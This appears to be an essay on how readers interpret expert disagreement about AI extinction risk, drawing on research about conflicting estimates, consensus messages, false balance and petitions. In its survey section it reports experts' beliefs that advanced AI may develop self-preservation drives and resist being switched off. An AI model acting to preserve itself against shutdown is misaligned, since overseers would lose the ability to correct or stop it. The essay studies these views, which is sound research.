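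Grace accepts part of the objection. She sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable, and would rather they led to further study than to decisions that rest on the exact figures. But she argues that even rough guesses are enough to refute the long-standing claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Governments also act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and she prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated ones of whoever is in charge.

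Compilers can collect both probability estimates and written answers. AI Impacts also asks a random subset of its respondents open questions, and Grace learned partly from their comments that some of the respondents who contributed to the "extinction" figure had been thinking of something other than extinction.

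## How readers interpret disagreement among experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 99 percent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A reader who sees both figures in one collection may conclude that the question is hard, that one of the two men is incompetent or biased, or that experts on this subject know nothing. Only the last conclusion counts as confusion in the sense used here, but a wrong guess about why the experts disagree also leaves the reader with a less accurate picture of them.

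### One wide range or two different numbers

Two experts who both put the risk of extinction at "1 to 20 percent" agree on an imprecise estimate, whereas two who say 1 percent and 20 percent disagree, though each is precise. A reader who trusts both experts equally and has no reason to favour any part of the range should reach the same figure in both cases.

| | Expert A | Expert B | The reader's estimate |
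|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecision | 1 to 20% | 1 to 20% | Midpoint of the range: (1 + 20) / 2 = 10.5% |
| Conflict | 1% | 20% | Average of the two: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5% |

People tend to dislike conflicting expert estimates more than a wide range that the experts agree on. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, which sets out a framework for research on the subject, separates doubt about the state of the world from doubt about the credibility of the sources. When experts share a wide range, readers are mainly unsure about the state of the world, but when experts contradict each other, readers also doubt the experts' credibility.

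*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people compared conflicting messages from two equally believable sources with vaguer messages on which the sources agreed. Both pairs carried the same amount of information. People generally preferred the vague agreement and considered the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspect the sources and puts them in the awkward position of having to disagree with at least one source.

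People clearly avoided conflicting sources when the outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. They preferred conflict when a bad outcome was likely, perhaps because the more hopeful source might be right. Extinction is a bad outcome, so readers may mind conflicting estimates of it less than the general finding suggests. But conflicting sources lost credibility whether the outcome was good or bad, so a reader could prefer that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree and still find both less credible.

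Insurers have to put a price on uncertainty, so their reactions to it are easy to measure. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries, who charged more to cover a risk when estimates of its probability conflicted than when they were merely imprecise. Evidently, people can be familiar with probability and still dislike conflicting estimates.

A later study of American insurers gave a weaker result. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 insurers to price cover against $100,000 of damage to a house. In the imprecise version, two firms of risk modellers both put the annual probability of the damage between 0.5 and 2 percent. In the conflicting version, one firm said 0.5 percent and the other said 2. Averaged over all hazards, insurers charged 4.5 percent more for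 one year's cover when the firms disagreed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither were the increases for hurricanes (13.9 percent) and floods (8.5 percent). For house fires, insurers charged 8.3 percent less when the firms disagreed, a barely significant difference.

The insurers' expectations differed between hazards too. When the two firms agreed on a single probability of fire, 70 percent of insurers saw nothing unusual in the estimates, compared with only 20 percent when the firms conflicted. For floods and hurricanes, conflict made no significant difference to how unusual the estimates seemed. Insurers have long records of house fires and expect modellers to agree about them. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so readers who understand this may not find it unusual that experts disagree. Readers who expect science to produce a single answer may react to disagreement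 more like the insurers did with fire.

*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2025) may explain part of the inconsistency between studies. Participants chose between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one, and they treated the uncertain option the same way whether its chances were given as a range or as two conflicting figures. They showed an overwhelming aversion to conflict only when they had to choose directly between a range and two conflicting figures that matched its endpoints. Someone reading about AI risk normally sees only one version, so the dislike of conflict may be weaker in practice than in experiments that present both side by side.

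Readers can also see conflict where there is hardly any. In *Conflict and Ambiguity*, Smithson tested 395 adults and found that they perceived conflict even between two ranges with the same midpoint, one inside the other. If one AI researcher says "5 to 15 percent" and another says "8 to 12 percent", both ranges center on 10 percent, and the second researcher is just more confident. A compiler who prints both ranges without comment may lead readers to think the researchers disagree.

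The opposite mistake is to merge a real dispute into a range. "Experts put the risk at between 1 and 20 percent" is true of both pairs in the table above. Gajdos and Vergnaud point out in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* that any method that turns conflicting estimates into one interval would give the same result if every expert had given that interval. Readers would probably prefer the merged sentence, but it hides the experts' disagreement. "One expert says 1 percent and another says 20" takes no more room and is more informative.

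### Disagreement compared with other kinds of uncertainty

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, 2020) suggests that the contrast holds beyond gambles and insurance. Gustafson and Rice sort uncertainty into four kinds: gaps in what scientists know, error margins around measurements, the provisional nature of scientific knowledge in general, and disagreement among scientists. In the experiments they reviewed, disagreement tended to have negative effects on audiences, while error margins and probability ranges tended to have positive effects or none.

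Readers who trust a claim less after learning that competent scientists dispute it may have understood the situation correctly. This negative reaction is a problem only if it goes further than the dispute justifies, for example if readers who learn that experts disagree about extinction also stop believing them about fraud or faulty chatbots.

Research on health news suggests that conflicting claims on some questions can lead people to doubt advice that experts agree on. In *Adverse Outcomes Associated With Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages* (2014), Rebekah Nagler used a national survey of Americans to study the effects of conflicting news about whether wine, fish, coffee and vitamins are good for people. Those who had seen more of this news were more confused about nutrition. They also had more negative beliefs about nutrition research and the advice based on it, which Nagler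 calls backlash. People with more confusion and backlash were more likely to doubt undisputed advice, such as to exercise and eat fruit and vegetables.

A survey of this kind can't establish causation, since people who already find nutrition advice annoying may be quicker to notice and remember contradictions. But if the same thing happens with AI, a collection could make readers discount expert advice on other subjects. A reader who has seen a dozen experts disagree about whether AI will end the world might pay less attention when they all warn that chatbots invent facts. Compilers can reduce this danger by separating the disputed claim from claims that the same experts accept.

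According to *Evidence that perceptions of and tolerance for medical ambiguity are distinct constructs*, American patients can judge that medical information is ambiguous without being averse to the ambiguity. A questionnaire that asks readers only whether experts disagree therefore doesn't measure whether the disagreement has put them off.

### How people explain scientific disputes

In *Why do scientists disagree?*, Dieckmann and Johnson (2019) studied what Americans think causes scientists to disagree. They showed 605 people a short description of a real dispute, about sea-level rise, marijuana or dark matter, and asked them to rate 30 possible causes. The answers fell into three groups, and the same groups appeared in a second sample of 373 people, who considered disputes about dietary salt and nanotechnology. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (never a cause) to 5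 (almost always a cause).

| Dispute | Methods and competence | Interests and values | Complexity and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.48 |
| Marijuana | 3.46 | 3.28 | 3.22 |
| Dark matter | 3.43 | 3.09 | 3.45 |
| Dietary salt | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.28 |
| Nanotechnology | 3.39 | 3.32 | 3.40 |

People sensibly blamed interests and values least for the dispute about dark matter, which offers no obvious way to make money. Otherwise the average ratings were close together, and people who rated one cause highly tended to rate the others highly too. Dieckmann and Johnson suspect that some of them were expressing a general mistrust of scientists and would have endorsed any explanation.

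When Americans considered why scientists disagree, they grouped "scientists use different research methods" with "scientists vary in competence". German readers in an earlier study had kept methods and competence apart, and Dieckmann and Johnson wonder whether Americans think there is only one right way to study a problem. If so, an American who reads that two AI researchers "take different approaches" may conclude that one of them is doing it wrong. Americans also did not distinguish self-interest from personal values, so they might read a remark about a researcher's "different outlook" as a suggestion that she is paid to hold it.

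#### Who favours which explanation

An earlier survey, *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), found that people's preferred explanation for expert disagreement varied with their ability and knowledge. The researchers gave 342 Americans forecasts on subjects from crime to climate change, some for 50 years ahead. Participants rated how much experts disagreed about each forecast, how complex and random the subject was, and how competent and biased the experts were.

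People who scored lower on tests of numeracy and reasoning tended to associate perceived disagreement among experts with incompetence. Higher scorers associated it about equally with complexity, randomness and bias. People who said they knew little about a subject also associated disagreement with incompetence, while people who said they knew more associated it with bias. Self-rated knowledge wasn't significantly related to test scores, so the readers most ready to suspect bias weren't necessarily the most able.

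Participants in this survey never said why they thought experts disagreed, so Dieckmann and colleagues inferred it, rather indirectly, from which ratings rose and fell together across the 56 forecasts. The 2019 study asked about causes directly and measured more of the participants' other characteristics. Neither education nor reasoning ability had an independent effect in that study, and trust in science predicted the ratings better. For nanotechnology, people with less trust in science rated all three kinds of cause higher, and political conservatism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories were associated with lower trust. For salt, a more familiar subject, these characteristics explained much less of the variation in the ratings.

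Few readers have firsthand knowledge of the dispute over advanced AI, so it probably resembles the dispute over nanotechnology more than the one over salt. If so, readers' general attitude to scientists will largely determine how they explain the disagreement. Americans in the Annenberg surveys doubted AI scientists' trustworthiness more than their competence, so readers are likely to guess that bias is the cause. A quarter of respondents to the Politico poll of September 2026 already saw AI leaders' warnings of extinction as marketing.

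### Why AI experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning to find out why experts disagree about AI risk. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10 percent replied. They rated how much they agreed with nine statements taken from common objections to AI safety research, and how familiar they were with several technical concepts. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

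The answers formed two clusters of belief. The first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", is the view that future AI systems have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is the view that sufficiently advanced systems develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The table gives average agreement by occupation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

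| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
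| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers differ greatly from the other two groups on most of these statements, but very few of them responded. Every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven people answered. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, so they may not be typical of their field.

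The clusters also group beliefs that tend to go together, which does not mean that every expert falls into one of two camps. Of the experts surveyed, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent (43 + 77 − 100) agreed with both statements and so held one belief from each cluster. These beliefs are compatible, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still work on it.

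#### Does unfamiliarity explain the scepticism?

Field also found that many experts didn't know the concepts on which the safety arguments rest. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because they help it reach that goal. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but according to his results section that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Fifty-eight percent were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

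Experts who knew concepts from AI safety research were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may stem from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

His data fit that conclusion but support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The safety researchers could have produced most of the correlation by themselves. They made up about 9 percent of the sample and scored about 1.45 standard deviations below everyone else on the belief that risks are overstated. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with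 the concept, an invented but plausible figure, and that among all the other experts familiarity had nothing to do with worry. The correlation would still be

−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.45 × 1.5) = −0.18.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. People who find AI frightening have more reason to read about scalable oversight than people who think the subject is silly. Field had each participant read a short text. Some read a summary of the safety arguments by Stuart Russell, and others read a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions by a clearly detectable amount. This result doesn't support the unfamiliarity explanation, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of it.

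Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than their colleagues about established machine learning techniques, such as Markov random fields. Field connects this with the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, in which researchers start from the faults of existing systems and ask which will get worse, and a philosophical one, in which they reason about very advanced systems that don't exist yet. An expert trained in one approach may consider the other's evidence irrelevant.

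The written comments suggest that some of the experts had different catastrophes or different kinds of AI in mind, and they could give very different probabilities of catastrophe partly for that reason. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", and another named the belief that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. A third thought the real danger was slow damage to society, for example from fake news and rising inequality, and one complained that people assume the warnings are only about large language models.

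### How readers' guesses compare

Each of the three lay explanations is partly right, but none quite describes what Field found. Incompetence comes closest to describing the gap in familiarity. But both sides have gaps, and an expert who has never heard of instrumental convergence may be excellent at their own work. It would be more accurate to say that the experts know different things.

Experts disagree about AI risk partly because the question is complex, since nobody has observed the systems it concerns. But complexity doesn't explain why the disagreement has a pattern. If experts were all guessing about the same hard question, their errors should be scattered, and an expert's view on whether AI can be switched off would be only weakly related to their view on whether it will have goals. The two views go together because both depend on what kind of thing the expert expects AI to be. A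 lay reader who has only heard of "the risk" may not realize that experts expect different kinds of AI.

Field didn't ask about money or career interests in his survey, so it can't show how much bias contributes to disagreement among experts. People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think the risks are overstated, as one would expect if their employers' interests influenced them, but only about 14 of them seem to have answered. Jedlička gives much more weight to vested interests, mainly financial ones, along with differences in background, expertise, politics and even religion, but he argues for this view without measuring these influences. Readers who suspect bias may be partly right, but it isn't the only cause, since academics without an AI company's backing also disagree with one another.

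### Does it help to explain the dispute?

If readers often guess wrong about why experts disagree, the obvious remedy is to tell them. Dieckmann and Johnson think this might reduce motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence so that it supports what one already believes. The people in their studies saw conflicting claims without an explanation for the disagreement, and fell back on their general attitudes. An explanation would give them a better basis for judgment. Dieckmann and Johnson didn't test this remedy, and they point out that it works only when someone knows the causes of the disagreement.

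Research on climate communication offers some indirect support. Anna Rabinovich and Thomas Morton, in *Unquestioned Answers or Unanswered Questions* (2012), gave people messages about climate change that expressed more or less uncertainty. People who saw science as a debate found the more uncertain messages more persuasive than did people who saw it as a search for absolute truth. The same difference appeared when the researchers had influenced which view participants held. So a short account of how science works can change how readers respond to uncertainty. But they measured willingness to act on the message, which is closer to persuasion than to understanding, and their messages described general uncertainty, not disagreement between named experts.

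The main objection to explaining why experts disagree is that readers can use the explanations to dismiss the experts they already disagree with. Dieckmann and Johnson foresee that scientists on each side might claim to be more competent or more disinterested than their opponents, and readers can make the same claims for the side they favour. A worried reader has grounds to ignore the sceptics if told that they know less about safety research, and a reader who dislikes alarm has grounds to ignore safety researchers if told that their careers depend on the danger. Both statements could be true, and a collection that printed both might leave each reader more confident in his original view.

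How strong the objection is depends on what kind of reason the compiler gives. Here are three ways to explain why two invented experts, Ms A and Mr B, give estimates of 20 and 1 percent:

- "Mr B has not studied the research on AI safety."
- "Ms A works for an organisation that exists to reduce AI risk."
- "Ms A expects future AI systems to have goals of their own and to resist being switched off. Mr B expects them to remain tools that people can turn off."

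The first two explanations are about the experts, and a partisan reader can use either to dismiss an expert. The third is about AI, and Ms A and Mr B would probably give it themselves. It won't stop readers from choosing a side, and someone who uses a chatbot only to write emails may well find Mr B's view more natural. But to choose, he has to think about whether a machine could resist being switched off, and he can change his mind if evidence on that appears. He also learns that Mr B's 1 percent depends on an assumption that Ms A rejects, which he couldn't have learned from the two numbers alone.

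A compiler still needs to disclose Ms A's employer and Mr B's field, but can do so in their entries without presenting either as the cause of the dispute. To find the real cause, the compiler can ask each expert why they think the other's figure is so different, and print an explanation only if both accept it as fair. If they can't agree on one, the compiler can honestly report that they disagree about both the risk and the reasons for their disagreement.

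Readers can still pick the side they prefer when a report leaves out the reasons experts disagree. Dieckmann and Johnson's participants had no explanation, and those who distrusted scientists still found reasons to blame the scientists. Explaining the experts' differing assumptions would at least give readers an alternative to those guesses, and seems worth doing even though no one has yet measured how well it works. Compilers should be more careful about attributing disagreement to experts' competence or motives, because those explanations have the least evidence behind them in the AI dispute and are the easiest to misuse.

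## Conveying how far experts agree

Experts who disagree about extinction can still agree on other questions, such as whether anyone should study the danger. A compiler can report such agreement in a consensus message, a short statement of how many experts accept a claim. Researchers have tested these messages mainly on climate change, where experts are almost unanimous. Few claims about AI have that much support, so only some of the climate results are likely to carry over.

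### The gateway belief model

On average, people guess that about 67 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, according to the *Consensus Handbook* (2018). The true figure is 97 percent, and only 13 percent of Americans know that it is above 90. The gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested in 2015, describes what should happen when someone corrects this mistake:

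1. A reader learns that 97 percent of climate scientists agree.
2. His perceived consensus, the share of experts he believes to agree, rises from 67 percent towards 97.
3. He becomes somewhat more convinced that humans are causing climate change, and more worried about it.
4. His belief and worry make him more willing to support public action.

Each step passes on only part of the change before it. Researchers measure the changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. If a is the message's effect on perceived consensus, b the effect of perceived consensus on belief, and c the effect of belief on support for action, then

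effect of the message on support, through belief = a × b × c.

If the message raises perceived consensus by 0.5 standard deviations, b is 0.2 and c is 0.4, then support rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.04 standard deviations. An experiment would need thousands of participants to detect an effect that small.

A 2022 meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination found that reading one consensus message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. Most of the climate experiments were American, so Većkalov and colleagues ran one with 10,527 people on six continents (*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, 2024). Some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and others read an unrelated message.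 The table's last column converts each effect into a percentage, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. A message with no effect would score 50 percent.

| Outcome | Effect of the message, in standard deviations | Share of message readers above the control group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
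| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message therefore informed people much more than it persuaded them. Perceived consensus is a belief about experts, so only the first row matters to a compiler who just wants readers to have an accurate picture of expert opinion, though the table would discourage a campaigner who wants new laws.

The participants were not typical of their countries. Većkalov and colleagues recruited them through social media, and 68 percent had a university degree. Before reading anything, participants underestimated the consensus by only 12 percentage points on average, so they had less to learn than most people.

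Researchers still disagree about the last step. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that highlighting the consensus increases support for public action, whereas Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against a direct effect. Both could be right, because the 27-country results are compatible with any effect between −0.03 and 0.08, which includes the 0.04 in the example above. But the evidence for the model's later steps is weaker than for the first, because experimenters decide at random who reads the message, but not who becomes more worried. If worried people also support climate policy, the worry may cause the support, or something else, such as living near a coast, may cause both.

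### Do some readers reject the message?

Readers who feel pushed towards a conclusion may resist it, which psychologists call reactance. Some experiments have found that climate consensus messages provoke reactance, particularly in conservatives, and one earlier study found signs that this could lower support for policy. To test whether the reaction was strong enough to matter overall, Rode and colleagues (2022) pooled 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants in total. They found a small positive effect on climate attitudes, of 0.09 standard deviations, which did not differ significantly between political groups. Consensus messages may therefore provoke reactance in some conservatives without turning them against the conclusion.

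In the 27-country experiment, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of the consensus at least as much as others did, mainly because their estimates had started lower. In a separate test in about 60 countries, however, consensus messages worked for liberals but not for other groups. Party loyalty is probably less of an obstacle for messages about AI, since in the 2025 Annenberg survey Americans' ratings of AI scientists hardly varied with their politics.

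### What agreement suggests about the experts

Readers can also take agreement as evidence about the experts themselves. Scientists may agree because they are skilled and check each other's work, which should lead them to the truth, but they can look just as united because they copy each other or all want the same grants. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested which explanation readers infer in *Learning from and about scientists*. They surveyed 2,545 Americans, of whom 847 were told only the level of agreement. Participants imagined that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed on human-caused climate change. At each level, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the claim was to be true and how skilled and biased the scientists were.

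As agreement among scientists rose from 50 to 99 percent, average belief in the claim rose by about 12 points. The perceived skill of the scientists who accepted the claim rose by about 7 points, and their perceived bias rose by about 5. A rational reader could react in the same way, although this combination may look contradictory.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50 percent chance of being true and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that experts in the field just follow one another. Followers end up almost unanimously behind the claim half the time, whether or not it is true. Independent experts do so half the time if it is true and 1 percent of the time if it is false. Then

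P(near-unanimity, if true) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5

P(near-unanimity, if false) = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157.

When the reader learns that the experts nearly all agree, he should raise his belief in the claim from 50 to 76 percent and his suspicion that the experts follow one another from 30 to 46 percent. If he had been certain from the start that the experts were independent, his belief in the claim would have risen to 98 percent.

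Orchinik and colleagues estimate that inferences about the scientists, mainly about their skill, accounted for 45 percent of the effect of agreement on belief. The share was 40 percent in a second sample and 9 percent in a third, so its size is uncertain. For 26 percent of participants, however, more agreement tended to lower belief in the claim, and 54 percent believed it less at 99 percent agreement than at 97. Two extra points of agreement would raise belief by only half a point on average, so careless answers could account for many of the falls between 97 and 99 percent. But carelessness alone should produce about as many rises as falls, so the excess of falls suggests that some people find 99 percent too good to be true.

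The participants judged a series of invented levels of agreement, which may have made them think harder about what each level meant than someone reading a single real figure would. The result is still relevant to AI, where many readers already suspect the experts' motives. If almost every researcher at an AI company called its product dangerous, a reader who thinks such warnings are marketing could take their agreement as evidence of a marketing plan.

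A compiler of expert opinion can explain how the experts reached their view. Orchinik and colleagues gave some participants a paragraph on the long history of climate science, which raised belief in the claim by about 2 points when the level of expert agreement was held constant. A paragraph on the institutions that limit bias had a less certain effect. Neither paragraph reduced perceived bias much. AI safety research has a much shorter history, so an equivalent paragraph might impress readers less.

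### Consensus messages about AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the gateway belief model to AI in two preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers committed to their plans before collecting data. It reports that consensus messages raised perceived consensus, which gave people more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These changes in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The messages worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and more through hope among people who were confident that they could.

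These results show that the model can work for a technology that most people know less about than the climate, but not what a consensus message about extinction would do. Hope makes people want to help, while fear can make them either act or give up. Supporting research into useful AI also requires no sacrifice from a reader, whereas accepting that AI is dangerous might mean giving up a product he likes. And someone compiling expert opinion has no near-unanimous view on extinction to report, since about half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment below 10 percent.

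#### When the majority is 65 percent

A closer match is a claim that most experts accept but many don't. A 2026 experiment on nuclear power tested one with 1,634 Americans. Participants guessed what share of a group supports building more nuclear power, saw the actual figure and then guessed again. Depending on the condition, the group was scientists, the participant's own party or the opposing party. Participants who saw the figure for scientists, 65 percent, raised their estimates by about 9 percentage points more than the others did, so a message about a moderate majority can change perceived consensus.

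The effect on attitudes was less encouraging. In the main analysis, a higher estimate of scientific support went with less trust in scientists and a less favourable view of nuclear power. The researchers suggest that people may feel bad when they learn how far their guess was from what scientists think. But in another analysis, raising one's estimate went with more trust and a more favourable view. Every participant also saw a figure for some group, so the experiment can't show how people would have felt without any message. It is safer to rely on the change in perceived consensus than on the apparent backlash.

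The more conservative participants were, the less they raised their estimates, with a gap of about 7 points between the two ends of the political scale. Conservatives may have trusted scientists less, or started with higher estimates and had less to correct. A dislike of nuclear power is very unlikely to be the reason, since Republicans favour it more than Democrats do.

A figure of 65 percent should raise perceived consensus among readers who had guessed 50 percent, but lower it among those who had guessed 80. Većkalov and colleagues also told some participants that 88 percent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This did not increase their worry or support for action beyond the effect of the 97 percent message. Participants had already guessed 84 percent on average, so they learned little from the figure. The researchers also wonder whether 88 percent leaves room for too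 many doubters to be convincing. If it does, compilers should expect the smaller majorities among AI researchers to be even less persuasive, though readers can still learn what those majorities are.

Some readers may not know what expert agreement means. Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change* describes a study in which researchers explained the idea of scientific consensus before telling people what most scientists think. This corrected mistaken beliefs about genetically modified food but was less effective for climate change. A collection on AI could easily include a sentence on why agreement among independent researchers counts as evidence, provided that the researchers in question are independent.

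### Signatures without a denominator

A signed statement is a consensus message that gives the number of experts who signed but not the number who could have signed. Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". They did not have to say how likely extinction is, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both sign.

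The AI company employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, also does not show how many eligible employees saw it. Its 1,386 signatories would be 28 percent of those employees if 5,000 saw it, but only 7 percent if 20,000 did. Even the right percentage would be hard to interpret, because some employees who agreed with the letter may not have signed for fear of losing their jobs.

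Opponents of a consensus can use the same method. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes a petition in which more than 31,000 people with science degrees denied that greenhouse gases are disrupting the climate. The petition's website argued that so many signatures proved there was no consensus. If 10 million people were eligible to sign, 0.3 percent of them did, and few of those would be climate scientists.

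*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports that a petition of this kind largely cancelled the effect of a consensus message when people saw the two together. Inoculation, in which people read a warning about misleading claims before encountering them, preserved up to two-thirds of the effect.

Compilers should be careful about giving readers a similar warning about letters on AI risk. The climate petition gave a false picture of expert opinion, but a letter from researchers who reject extinction warnings could be honest. A field of 20,000 researchers, split 60 to 40, could easily produce two opposing letters with 2,000 signatures each. Warning readers against one of them would be taking a side. It would be fairer to print both counts with the number of people eligible to sign, or to use a survey, in which people on both sides at least answer the same question.

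#### What the public thinks of the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, polled 2,407 American adults soon after the statement appeared and adjusted the results to match the national population. Fifty-nine percent agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. When asked about support instead of agreement, 58 percent supported it and 22 percent opposed it.

Despite this agreement, 68 percent of respondents in the same poll said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15 percent, but the most common answer was around 1 percent. The poll can't show whether the signatories influenced anyone, because it had no comparison group that read the same sentence without knowing that experts had signed it.

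Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 people whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave several.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
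| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection concerned how AI compares with pandemics and nuclear war, or with problems the statement leaves out, such as climate change. One respondent agreed that AI was not inherently good but thought it unfair to put it on the same scale as major world crises. Younger people were especially likely to raise other priorities (43 percent, against 28 percent of older people). These respondents objected to how AI was ranked against other problems, without necessarily rejecting what experts think about extinction, so a compiler who counted them as sceptics would misreport their views.

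Rethink Priorities warns that some of the reasons people gave may be rationalisations, since people don't always know why they hold an opinion. Even so, their comments show that a single sentence can combine several claims. A compiler could ask experts separately whether AI could cause extinction, how likely that is and how the problem ranks against others. Readers could then see which of these points the experts agree on.

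### False balance

Journalists often quote one expert from each side of a dispute. This becomes false balance when the sides get equal space even though more experts support one of them. *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* calls the usual remedy "weight of evidence" reporting, in which journalists quote both sides and add where most experts stand. The BBC has adopted this approach.

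Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether the remedy works even when readers know the exact split. In the first set of experiments, Americans saw a table of how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. Critics agreed that five films were good and were divided over the other five. Participants then estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Some also read an excerpt from each film's best review and one from its worst, with labels explaining how Koehler had chosen them.

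People who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the divisive ones, even though they already had the counts and the excerpts should have made little difference. The effect was largest when participants had to score each excerpt first, which made them pay attention to it. They gave the good films 84 points on average, while people who saw only the table gave them 89. In the two versions without this step, the difference was about 2 points. These distortions are small, but the participants had better information than almost any newspaper reader.

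In another experiment, 393 people each read about one of four economic claims and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, were uncertain or disagreed.

| Claim | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
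| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Half of the participants also read two comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. For the carbon tax and the taxis, the comments clearly reduced how much agreement participants perceived, and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the two disputed claims. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments didn't change how much agreement people perceived.

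Koehler offers several possible explanations. Readers may not allow enough for the fact that the dissenter was picked for disagreeing, as Enke's experiments on selection would suggest. Two opposing quotations may also make them imagine two camps of similar size, or the conflict may make them less certain about everything. Koehler did not test these explanations against each other. The subjects he used, films and economics, also don't provoke the strong prior opinions that people have about climate change.

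Whether quoting one AI expert from each side misleads readers depends on the claim. In Field's survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a pair of opposing quotations would understate their agreement. A pair would be closer to the truth on whether those risks are overstated, since 43 percent agreed that they are. With extinction estimates, the usual problem is that both quotations come from the extremes. Quoting Yampolskiy at 99 percent and LeCun near zero represents each side once, but about half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave answers above 1 percent and below 25 percent.

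### Choosing a format

A compiler has at least four ways to present a split, and only some have been tested.

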